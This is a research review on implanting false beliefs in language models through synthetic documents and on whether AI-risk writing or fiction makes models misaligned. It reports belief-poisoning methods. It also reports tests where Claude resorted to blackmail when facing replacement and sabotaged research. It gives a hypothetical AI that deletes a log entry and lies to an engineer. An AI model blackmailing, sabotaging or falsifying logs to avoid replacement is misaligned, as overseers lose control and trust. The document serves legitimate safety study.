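The finetuned models applied most of these claims in practical tasks and kept asserting them through a four-turn debate, although they often abandoned the egregious ones under scrutiny. Giving a model time to reason made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which was trained to reason at length, switched between the false and true versions in at most about a tenth of its reasoning traces.

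When the researchers asked the model trained on the Fibonacci claim to repair a trading program, it cited the research of Dr. Marconi, an invented authority, as the basis for its changes. A model can thus learn a name in a training document along with the claim, whether or not the name also affects how much the model learns.

### Famous names, invented names and plain language

For the credibility test, Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, produce four altered versions of the finished corpus. They told Claude to change as little else as possible. The first version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. The second used believable invented names. The third had no affiliations or other markers of credibility. The fourth kept the content but put the technical language into lay terms.

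Models believed the claims to the same degree whether the documents used famous names, invented names or no names. The researchers show this in a graph without exact figures and conclude that models "do not update strongly based on the people and institutions making claims". If a famous name made a model learn much more from a document, this experiment should have shown it.

The test could have missed a smaller effect because, with 40,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was already close to the maximum when measured with open questions. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a test in that range would be more sensitive.

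The test also had no disreputable source. Its attributions ranged from famous names to no name at all, so it could not show whether a model learns less from a source with a bad record, as the alias experiments suggest. Crediting the same claims to a well-known hoax site would have matched those experiments more closely. Even the version without names kept many signs of reliability, because a textbook passage still reads like a textbook without its author's name.

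Lay language lowered belief on some tests, most clearly on Context Comparison, in which the model reads the full true and false universe contexts and decides which is more likely to be true. Those contexts are highly technical, so a model trained on plain prose sees the claim in unfamiliar wording. The drop could reflect this mismatch rather than lower trust in plain writing. Slocum and colleagues also caution that the change was less controlled than a swap of names, because the rewriting often made documents more generic, and they find it difficult to say what caused the drop. Rewriting the test's contexts in lay language as well would help to separate the explanations, since a mismatch would then lower the scores of the model trained on technical documents instead.

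Real posts from a source of low standing can also teach a model a false claim. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a Qwen3.5 model trained on Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed there had been more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts supplied 100 passages, less than 2 percent of the training tokens. After training, the model presented the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 summaries, opinions and briefings, although most of the prompts didn't mention arson. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

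The model learned the claim without a credible source, though the numbers are small and varied between training runs from 2 to 8 answers out of 12. Tian and Rizoiu did not test the claim with a newspaper or the police as its source, so the model might have learned it more strongly from a better source.

### Documents labeled as false

A disclaimer is a stronger cue than a missing name because it states outright that the text is untrue. Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers at the top of every training document. The shortest said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one summarized the universe context and identified the false parts. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". They also tried disclaimers in synthetic user-assistant chats, and instructions to pretend that the claim was true.

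| Label during training | Format | Belief in plausible claims | Belief in egregious claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, short or detailed | Documents | Little or no change | Lower |
| Disclaimer | Chats | No change | Lower |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | Lower, mainly on Context Comparison | None |
| Instruction to pretend | Chats | None | None |

When asked whether the labeled documents were trustworthy, the models found the disclaimer and recognized the documents as false. Training on the same documents still implanted the plausible claims. Either the models did not use this ability during training, or using it did not affect what they learned.

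This result is evidence against the view that a model treats text according to the meaning of its label, because an explicit statement that a claim is false should then have had a large effect on every grade of claim. Disclaimers may have worked better on egregious claims because the model already had a well-established answer that agreed with them, whereas it had no other answer for an event after its cutoff. But the lack of another answer cannot be the only reason disclaimers failed, because they also failed on claims that contradicted the models' earlier training text, such as the one about Dustin Johnson.

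Signs that a document was artificial had as little effect on what the models learned as statements that it was false. The original Llama model rated the unlabeled documents about most claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the labeled ones, but finetuning on the unlabeled documents still changed its answers. After finetuning, the models rated documents about their implanted claim as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Learning a claim can therefore make a model rate the source more favorably.

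The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning, then used that method to implant beliefs in the model. The earlier training did not weaken the implanted beliefs.

### Why pretending differs from fiction

The instruction to pretend was the only label that kept the model from believing any of the claims, and it worked only in chats. Each training chat opened with a message that presented the false universe context, called it false, and told the assistant to answer as if it were true. When the researchers tested the model without this message, it showed no belief in the claims. The chat format alone doesn't explain this, because chats that assert a claim without such an instruction can implant it as effectively as documents do.

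Slocum and colleagues think the instruction puts the model into a role, and training then changes the part of the model that plays the role rather than the part that answers in its normal character. They did not test this directly. The opening message also contained the whole false story, so the model could predict the assistant's replies from that text and had less to store in its weights. Copying from the message is probably not the full explanation, because the detailed disclaimer also contained a summary of the story and barely reduced belief in the plausible claims.

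These results do not show that a model keeps fiction apart from fact in the same way. In the chats, the assistant itself was pretending, and every conversation began with an instruction to pretend. That instruction worked only partly in documents, and a novel is a document that a model learns to predict word by word. Novels also do not tell their readers to pretend, and most passages of a novel that a model sees in training have nothing similar before them.

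The pretend chats also differ from stories in that they stated false facts in the sober tone of an assistant giving advice, while a story more often shows events and leaves its general claims implicit. This could make a story's claims harder to learn for reasons unrelated to pretending. The invented names in the credibility test are not evidence about fiction either, because the documents that contained them presented their claims as fact.

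Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including places from famous stories, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as the Ondari River. Models finetuned in the standard way on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. A model trained on documents about many false facts, each beginning with a tag that stated its fact, kept most of this ability. Stating a text's premise may therefore limit the wider damage from training on it. However, the second model was also trained on ordinary instructions and some documents about true facts, which may have helped.

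Models may also represent implanted claims a little like hypothetical ones. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements and examined which features of the activations it used. Some of these features respond to hypothetical scenarios, and others respond to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected their style rather than uncertainty about their claims.

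### What did change belief

Slocum and colleagues did not measure every influence on a common scale, so we can rank them only roughly. Prior plausibility and the number of documents come first, because a claim could fail altogether if either was too low. Consistency between documents and direct restatement of the claim come next, followed by diversity, which mattered for some tests and hardly at all for others. Technical language ranks well below these, and famous names rank last.

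The researchers measured each claim's plausibility by the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests of belief. The model's own plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

A small study of the models' activations conflicts with this less than it first seems to. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that statements with extreme prior probabilities shifted more than those near 0.5. The study implanted three egregious claims in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights and used a probe to estimate how strongly the model represented each statement as true. In the larger model, the estimate for a false claim about baking cakes rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the estimate for a claim about a new dwarf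 planet rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The cake claim moved much further but still ended far below the planet claim. A low prior leaves more room for a shift and can still keep training from fully implanting the claim. Training on false facts also made the probe worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones, which would pull extreme values toward the middle.

Slocum and colleagues compared training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. By 10,000, models gave mostly false answers about the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. Repetition could partly replace new text. When the researchers used fewer documents but repeated each one more often to keep the amount of training constant, belief in the more plausible claims did not fall. For one egregious claim, though, the rate of false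 answers to open questions fell from 80 to 50 percent when models trained on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000.

To study document quality, the researchers began with a deliberately poor set. Its documents contradicted the universe context, referred to the claim only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the set with one aim at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context improved belief substantially, and so did stating its content more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic helped much less. Documents also worked better than the same number of tokens of plain explanatory text, so direct statement was not sufficient by itself.

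The researchers tested the effect of diversity by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a corpus that only paraphrased the universe context. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but varied documents worked much better on tests that required the model to apply the claim in a new setting.

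Tian and Rizoiu's experiments show how much the results of these two kinds of test can differ. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. On direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers then used a guessing game in which a fixed program picked a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often when the model had been trained on false statements than when it had been trained on true ones.

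The low figures may partly reflect the uniform training sentences, as the results on diversity would suggest. The game was also an unusual test. The program corrects any single wrong answer, so a false belief has to affect several answers to change the outcome. Still, testing the effect of a credible source only with direct questions could miss a difference in how widely a model applies the claim. Slocum and colleagues avoided this by using several kinds of test.

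### How much exposure a model needs

False statements on the web usually appear alongside true ones, so implanting a claim with thousands of documents that all agree is an extreme case. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on short texts about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They varied the share of texts that gave the right answer, and the rest gave a plausible wrong one.

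| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Between a quarter and a third of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. When true and false texts were evenly split, the models therefore still gave the right answer somewhat more often than the wrong one, presumably because of what they had learned before. With only false texts, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 80 short texts per fact. That is far fewer than the thousands of documents Slocum and colleagues needed, but these models were smaller, the facts were simpler, and the training text covered nothing else. The training also damaged some models, which late in training could no longer explain their wrong answers and produced repetitive fragments.

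Churina and colleagues wrote the claims in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose. Each claim appeared in every style, so the experiment shows the effect of the share of false text, not the effect of style. The total amount of text was also fixed, so each added false text replaced a true one, and the results cannot show whether the models responded to having more false texts or fewer true ones.

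In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed the text used in real pretraining. They worked with the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. OLMo 2 comes with its training text and copies of the model saved during training, so they could return to a point just before the model learned a fact, edit the documents that came next, and repeat that stretch of training.

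For a fact such as the capital of France, the researchers first replaced documents containing both "France" and "Paris". Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed the learning completely, but affected 17 to 44 percent of documents instead of at most 5 percent. Moving documents with both names earlier in training made the model learn the facts sooner. In each case, the model's learning of other facts hardly changed.

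Only a fraction of the documents with both names contained enough information to answer the question, so a model seems to learn a fact partly from many documents that never state it. This fits the finding that variety helps a model apply an implanted claim. It also limits how much a credible source could add to a single document's effect, because that effect depends on all the other training data about the subject.

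Churina and colleagues made text on a subject contradict itself, while Nadkarni and colleagues varied the amount of text on a subject. Both found that exposure could change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Neither compared credible documents with dubious ones, and both varied exposure widely, so their results do not rule out a modest effect of credibility when exposure is equal.

### How these results fit with the alias experiments

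The alias experiments found that a source's record affected learning, while the test with famous names found no effect. Both results can be correct because the cues were very different. Each random tag had a fixed position and a consistent record. A famous university's name, by contrast, appears in pretraining text next to sound research, misquoted research, advertising and campus novels. A document may also mention the name only after making its claim, and even the tags had little or no effect in that position.

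The synthetic documents also supported one another. In the second stage of the alias experiments, a model had to learn what each new alias meant from only a short definition. In synthetic document finetuning, thousands of different documents repeat the claim, explain it and build on it. With that many documents, even an ideal reader would care little about the source. Suppose a reader gives the claim a probability of 0.1 at first, and that a credible document is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, while a weak one is only 1.1 times as likely. After one document, the probability rises to 0.18 with the credible source and 0.11 with the weak one. After 100 independent documents, it is above 0.99 in both cases. An ideal reader would give the synthetic documents less weight than this because they all derive from one description, but training makes no such adjustment.

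The disclaimer results are harder to reconcile with the alias results, since the disclaimers were as fixed and prominent as any tag. The difference may be that learning from definitions under the unreliable tag had made the model's predictions worse, while the finetuning data of Slocum and colleagues contained no such penalty for learning from documents with a disclaimer. If so, a model learns less from text with a given label when learning from earlier text with that label has made its predictions worse, and the label's meaning in English matters little. An experiment could test this by first training a model on many documents with a disclaimer, together with questions and their true answers, and then training it on new documents with the same disclaimer.

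Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence that a model trained on many facts under one label can come to accept new claims that carry it. They used the same tag throughout and varied the number of different facts inside it during training. On simple questions about new false facts in the tag, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after 100 training facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and results were lower on false facts from two public datasets. Unlike in the alias experiments, the tag was also in the prompt when the model answered, so the result shows only that a model can learn to rely on a label while reading it.

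## The argument that earnest AI-risk writing shapes models more than fiction

Earnest essays and research papers describe AI systems that deceive their developers, seek power or resist shutdown. The experiments on reliability cues suggest that models might learn more from this writing than from stories in which computers do the same things.

### The argument in steps

No published work seems to state this argument in full, but several contain parts of it. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, claims that pretraining a powerful model on a post that predicts bad goals in such models makes it more likely to adopt those goals. In Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner observes that the misbehavior of real models often matches what blog posts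 and research papers had predicted. He doesn't rank research above fiction there, and the article treats both as possible causes.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' 2024 summary proposes that models internalize a text better if it seems useful for predicting other text. This could explain why earnest writing about AI risk would shape models more than fiction does, but they did not apply the idea to writing about AI, and they list its implications for safety as an open question.

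A reconstruction from these parts has five steps:

1. During training, a model distinguishes sincere text from fiction.
2. Sincere expert text has helped the model predict other text more than fiction has.
3. A model internalizes more from text that resembles text which has helped it in this way, so it internalizes more from expert writing about AI risk than from stories about AI.
4. What it internalizes is a general belief about AI, such as "advanced AI systems deceive their developers".
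5. The assistant that developers build from the model applies this belief to itself and acts on it.

Even if all of these steps hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The steps compare the effects of single texts, but a model's behavior depends on all of its training text. Suppose a research paper influences a model three times as much as a story of the same length, but the training text contains ten stories for every paper. Fiction then has more than three times the total influence. The steps also consider only how text affects behavior through claims the model comes to accept. If fiction can affect behavior in another way, it could influence a model that believes none of it.

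### Telling sincere text from fiction

Trained models can usually distinguish fact from fiction when asked, as an unaltered model did when Sutradhar and Roger tested it on real and invented things. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts fictional claims in a separate category, for statements that a model may recognize but that are neither true nor false about the world.

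The argument requires that models learn differently from earnest writing and fiction, not just that they can tell them apart. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier tests of disclaimers. They finetuned models on synthetic documents about six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Several sentences before and after each document stated that the story was false. In the main experiment, on a model with 397 billion weights, finetuning raised belief in the claims from 2.5 to 88.6 percent, nearly as high as the 92.4 percent reached without warnings. When the model read the same documents in its prompt instead of being finetuned on them, belief was only 15.3 percent.

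Labeling the claims as fictional also failed to keep models from believing them. In a smaller model, belief rose from 12 percent to more than 97 percent. But these documents were imitation nonfiction with a label attached, so they differed from a novel in nearly every sentence.

In the online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a reader asked why models don't treat Harry Potter as real if labels have so little effect. One of the researchers replied that many other documents show that Harry Potter is a character in books and films. He also recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". Belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. Another researcher had trained a model on documents about an invented earthquake in San Francisco. The model's reasoning often mentioned the earthquake and then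 dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film, although he suspected that the training had been too weak.

This explanation does not fully cover stories about AI. Articles about *2001: A Space Odyssey* describe HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew, as a character, but there is less reason to add that real computers don't behave this way. A model could therefore learn that HAL never existed and still predict that other AI systems will act like HAL.

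Some writing about AI risk is sincere but fictional in form. *AI 2027* is a forecast in which AI systems develop goals that their makers did not intend. Its authors defend it in earnest, but they tell it as a narrative with an AI character called Agent-4, and the publication *Transformer* calls it a doomsday story. A model that sorted text into sincere writing and fiction could plausibly put it in either group.

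### Which text helps prediction more

Learning fiction about AI can help a model predict a good deal of nonfiction, even though the stories aren't true, because journalists and researchers quote them, compare real systems with them and complain about their influence. Transformer's article opens with *I, Robot* and *2001*. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* mentions the Terminator and R2-D2. It is the AI Futures Project's reply to critics who feared that scenarios like *AI 2027* might come true because people wrote them. A technical paper that few people cite may help a model predict much less.

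Fiction can also help models in less obvious ways. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. One was trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 2 billion words from a mixture that included novels. On Wikipedia articles that were in neither training set, the Wikipedia version was better overall, but the version trained on novels was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could". The novels had made it better at modeling how people appear in text. This result concerns the use of language, so it does not show that training on novels makes a model treat their claims as true.

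Expert style is also an imperfect guide, because companies and campaigners use it for advocacy and some scholarly papers turn out to be wrong. Retracted papers are an extreme case. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a retracted paper's conclusions in answer to a related question, even though they identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The researchers warn that the training text may have included copies of papers from before they were retracted.

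A further problem is that other training text could not yet have confirmed most forecasts about AI, because the events they describe had not happened when the forecasts were written. Models might still learn more from expert forecasts because expert writing is generally accurate, but the tests with famous names and technical language give little support for this.

Later reports of deceptive models could give the forecasts a track record. Turner sees three possible reasons why observed misbehavior matches the forecasts: the writers may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the writing may have helped cause the behavior. Any of these would make the forecasts more useful for predicting later text about AI.

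### Warnings, forecasts and assertions

Writers on AI risk seldom claim that all AI systems deceive people. Their statements mean different things, and a careful reader would draw different conclusions about a particular system from each.

| Kind of statement | Example | What follows about a particular system |
|---|---|---|
| General assertion | AI systems hide their goals. | It hides its goals. |
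| Conditional | A misaligned AI would hide its goals. | It hides its goals if it is misaligned. |
| Forecast | Within ten years, some AI systems will probably hide their goals. | Very little, if the system is in use today. |
| Warning | Developers should test AI systems for hidden goals. | It might have hidden goals. |
| Report of a test | One model hid its goal in 12 of 100 runs. | Such behavior is possible, and in that model it was uncommon. |

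Dropping a condition can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose 5 percent of AI systems are misaligned, and a misaligned system has a 90 percent chance of hiding its goals, while an aligned one never does. The chance that a randomly chosen system hides its goals is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. A language model that had retained "would hide its goals" but lost "misaligned" would put the chance at 90 percent.

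*Negation Neglect* suggests when models lose such qualifications. When documents presented a claim as having only a 3 percent chance of being true, models still learned it as true. But when the researchers wrote a denial into the sentence that stated the claim, belief fell to 0 percent for one claim and 7 percent for another. Words such as "may" and "if" usually appear inside the sentence they qualify, so models might retain them too, although the researchers tested this placement only with outright denials. A paper or scenario that states its assumptions once and continues for pages in the present tense more closely resembles the documents whose warnings had little effect.

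A careful reader does not form a general belief about AI from a conditional or a warning. The argument therefore requires models to recognize sincere expertise and yet learn "AI systems deceive people" from "a misaligned AI would deceive us". Both could happen, since a model may recognize a style without retaining a condition. But such a model would not learn the way a sensible reader who trusts experts does, and that resemblance gave the argument much of its appeal.

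### From a belief about AI to the assistant's behavior

Reading that burglary is common does not turn a person into a burglar, because acting on a belief also requires a motive. The argument includes no explanation of where an assistant's motive would come from. In a language model, however, expectation leads to action more directly, because a model that predicts that an AI in a given situation will lie may write the lie.

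Earnest AI-risk writing can shape an assistant's behavior only if the model predicts that the assistant will behave like AI systems in general. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It apparently predicted different behavior from Claude than from an unfamiliar AI, so what a model learns about AI in general need not determine how the assistant behaves under its own name.

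AI Futures Project argues that post-training affects an assistant's values more than pretraining text does. Claude, for example, seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. The group also expects post-training to use a growing share of the computing power that goes into a model, and so to have a growing influence on the model's values. It says it knows of no formal argument that a larger share of computing power leads to more influence.

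A model could find it easier to apply a description of one named system than a claim about AI as a whole. An expert consulted by AI Futures Project was more concerned about research papers on a specific model, because a later model might identify with it. However, Berglund and colleagues found that a model that could recite a chatbot's description usually failed to act on it, so recognizing itself in a text might not be enough to change an assistant's behavior.

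### Fiction as a source of characters

Fiction could influence a model's behavior even if the model does not treat the story as true. In training, the model learns to predict what a character does in a given situation. If a later prompt puts the assistant in a similar situation, the most likely continuation may be what the character did.

Kutasov and colleagues use this idea to explain why Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests where it faced replacement. They think that where post-training had not prepared the model for this situation, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. They consider science fiction the most likely source of those expectations. As evidence, they report that training on clearly fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehavior. This result shows that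 fiction can influence behavior, but not that science fiction caused the original problem, since the same expectations could have come from research papers.

A story also gives reasons for what a character does. Kutasov and colleagues chose stories partly because a narrator can describe how a character reaches a decision, which a list of correct actions leaves out. A novel about a deceptive computer could likewise teach a model the reasoning that leads the computer to lie.

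Turner's post draws on a study that used influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training text contributed to an output. One influential text for an answer in which an AI wanted to keep running was a script featuring HAL. In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the next text on the list was about an exhausted man facing a snake in a desert, with no AI in it. Schoen concluded that models understand self-preservation without stories about AI. He worried instead that such stories might lead a model to continue in the role of a misaligned AI after one bad action.

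Research, like fiction, can give models characters to imitate. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude 4, which Transformer cites, an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training text included published transcripts of the experiments. The transcripts came from earnest work by experts, but they show an AI deceiving people much as a story would. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models, groups fictional depictions of AI with technical safety papers.

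### Reactions that teach an unstated belief

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a text can teach something it never asserts. The experiment was based on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to, explains and copes with events. If the theory also described language models, training a model on the reactions alone should also produce the belief, the explanations and the ways of coping.

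The researchers chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For each belief, another language model wrote about 340 short replies to questions about everyday events, such as what went through the speaker's mind when a bus was late. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs. Words that named a belief appeared in no more than 1.2 percent of the replies. The researchers then finetuned a separate version of each of ten models for every belief. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights.

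They tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. The model's choice was the reply with the highest average probability per token. Five parts of the questionnaire covered subjects that the training questions had not asked about, including how the speaker copes and why an event happened. On these parts, the models chose the trained belief in 31 to 41 percent of cases, compared with 16.7 percent before training. Training on emotionally neutral replies had no such effect. The effect also did not depend on sentences that gave the belief away. Training on the half of the replies from which the belief was harder to infer had a smaller effect overall, but the effect spread to the other subjects in the same proportion.

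The training also changed behavior on an unrelated task. The researchers added the option "I don't know" to questions from *TruthfulQA*. On questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, the version trained on "incapable" replies gave this option 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that the "capable" version did. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies, so the model had not simply learned to repeat it.

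The researchers trained models on reactions presented in four formats, using the same sentences in each. This result is the most useful for a comparison with fiction. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often each model chose the trained belief on the five untrained parts.

| Presentation during training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
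| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Text that reports a character's thoughts, as novels do, kept at least three quarters of the effect. Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' answers about Sam, about themselves, and even about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training text. If the same happens with stories about AI, a fictional computer's thoughts could affect how a model answers questions about itself.

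The comparison has limits. Every training set expressed a single belief, whereas a novel has many characters who disagree. Wu and colleagues found that mixing in replies expressing another belief weakened the effect more than mixing in neutral ones. The effect also shrank to between 44 and 88 percent of its original size when the models answered as an ordinary assistant or without a stated role. None of the training text was about AI, and the trained models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1 percent of questions in a standard test.

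The trained beliefs also depended little on the situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt ("Say something.") from its score in the actual situation, the effect in Llama 3.1 fell to 6.1 points and no longer favored the particular belief the model had trained on. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that depicted reactions can change a model's general outlook than to the idea that a familiar situation triggers a learned role. Either effect would let fiction influence a model without making a credible claim, which the reliability argument leaves out.

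### One deception, told twice

Imagine an AI system that manages a company's servers and learns that engineers will replace it that evening. It deletes an entry from a log, and when an engineer asks whether it has touched the log, it says no.

A research report states that an AI system facing replacement lied in 12 of 100 test runs. It explains that the researchers had given the system a goal that its replacement would frustrate, and it advises developers to keep logs where such a system cannot edit them. A short story covers one evening from the point of view of a system called Iris, which dreads being replaced, reasons that it should lie, and does so.

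If the reliability argument is right, training on the report should make a model more likely to say that AI systems falsify logs, and its behavior should change with that belief. The story should have little effect on either. If fiction instead influences models by supplying characters, the story should affect what the model does when it faces replacement and an engineer questions it, even if its answers about AI in general stay the same.

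| Training text | Reliability argument | Fiction as a source of characters |
|---|---|---|
| The report, in plain language and without a named source | Smaller effect than the original report | Same effect as the original report |
| The report, with full transcripts of the 12 deceptive runs | Little additional effect | Much more deception in similar situations |
| The story, rewritten as a summary of its plot | Little effect, as before | Smaller effect than the full story |
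| The story, with a label stating that it is fiction | Even less effect than before | Same effect as the unlabeled story |

A model that accurately learned the report's figures would expect an honest answer in 88 of 100 cases. If it had previously expected deception more often, the report could even make it less inclined to lie. The story has no such figures, and the only AI in it lies. Researchers create a similar imbalance when they publish transcripts of only the most striking runs.

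*AI 2027* would be a poor test of the two accounts because both predict an effect. It is a serious forecast by named authors, but it also gives a fictional AI motives and follows what it does. A better experiment would keep the deception and the text's length fixed, and separately vary whether the text claims to be true and whether it shows the AI's words and reasoning. Researchers would then have to measure what the model says about AI systems and what it does when it has a chance to deceive.

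## What training on documents about AI shows about this argument

If writing about AI affects how models behave, then changing the amount or content of that writing in their training text should change their behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on collections of text that differed mainly in their writing about AI.

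### Removing and adding text about AI

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, the researchers first removed most documents about AI. Their filter dropped any document that mentioned a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, a safety organization such as Redwood Research, a developer such as OpenAI, or a technical term such as "LLM". It also dropped documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text. Some of the removed text had little to do with AI, such as a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

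Other models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about an AI facing a dilemma. In one set, the AI takes the aligned action, the one its developers would want, and in the other it takes a misaligned action, such as hiding a security flaw from its overseers. Language models wrote about 14.9 million of these documents, or 11 billion tokens, covering 2,671 dilemmas. Some models trained on them throughout, where they made up about 1 percent of the text, and others only during midtraining. A last group trained on them only in a short final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents.

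The researchers then presented the dilemmas as questions with two answers. In one, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these questions from earnest writing about AI risk, including *AI 2027*, research blogs and podcast interviews. It wrote another 1,503 questions from an AI safety textbook, and no synthetic documents covered those. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

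| Text about AI in training | Covered dilemmas | Textbook questions | Covered dilemmas, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned documents added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned documents added in the final stage | 74% | 68% | 46% |
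| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned documents added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned documents added in the final stage | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The second row is the most relevant to real training, because nobody wrote the removed text for the experiment. Removing it lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 14 points on the covered dilemmas and 18 on the textbook questions. But the filter removed research papers, news, novels and neutral technical writing together, so the result does not show which kind of text caused the drop.

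The 45 percent for ordinary web text is also hard to interpret. A model that guessed would score 50 percent, and so would one that always picked the first answer, since each question appeared with its answers in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so its score may partly reflect trouble with the question format rather than an expectation that AI systems misbehave. Trouble with the format can't explain why models that trained on misaligned documents late scored 60 percent or more, well above chance.

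The timing of the documents mattered more than their number. Models given misaligned documents only in midtraining or the final stage trained on about a tenth as many tokens of them as the model given them throughout, but their scores rose far more. Ordinary writing about AI risk is scattered through pretraining, where the misaligned documents had the least effect.

### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed the differences between them but didn't remove them. The model trained on aligned documents throughout still had a rate of misaligned answers 22 percentage points lower than the model trained on ordinary text. The benefit of removing web text about AI shrank from 14 percentage points to 4, although it was about 10 when the prompt included "You are an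 AI assistant."

One result contradicts a simple version of self-fulfilling misalignment. After post-training, the model that had trained on misaligned documents throughout gave misaligned answers less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target that behavior. If so, pretraining on a lot of writing about deceptive AI might make a model easier to correct. The same model's misalignment score had also dropped early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers have no clear explanation.

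Further finetuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed the scores models had after post-training. But finetuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made models give broadly misaligned answers, and earlier training on aligned documents did not consistently prevent this.

The researchers also ran their questions on other developers' models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers had not used these documents, chose the misaligned answer 15 percent of the time after post-training, close to the 13 percent for the best model in the study. The comparison is rough because Olmo 3 is more capable and had more extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning. Still, a model evidently doesn't need special documents about well-behaved AI to have a low rate of misaligned answers.

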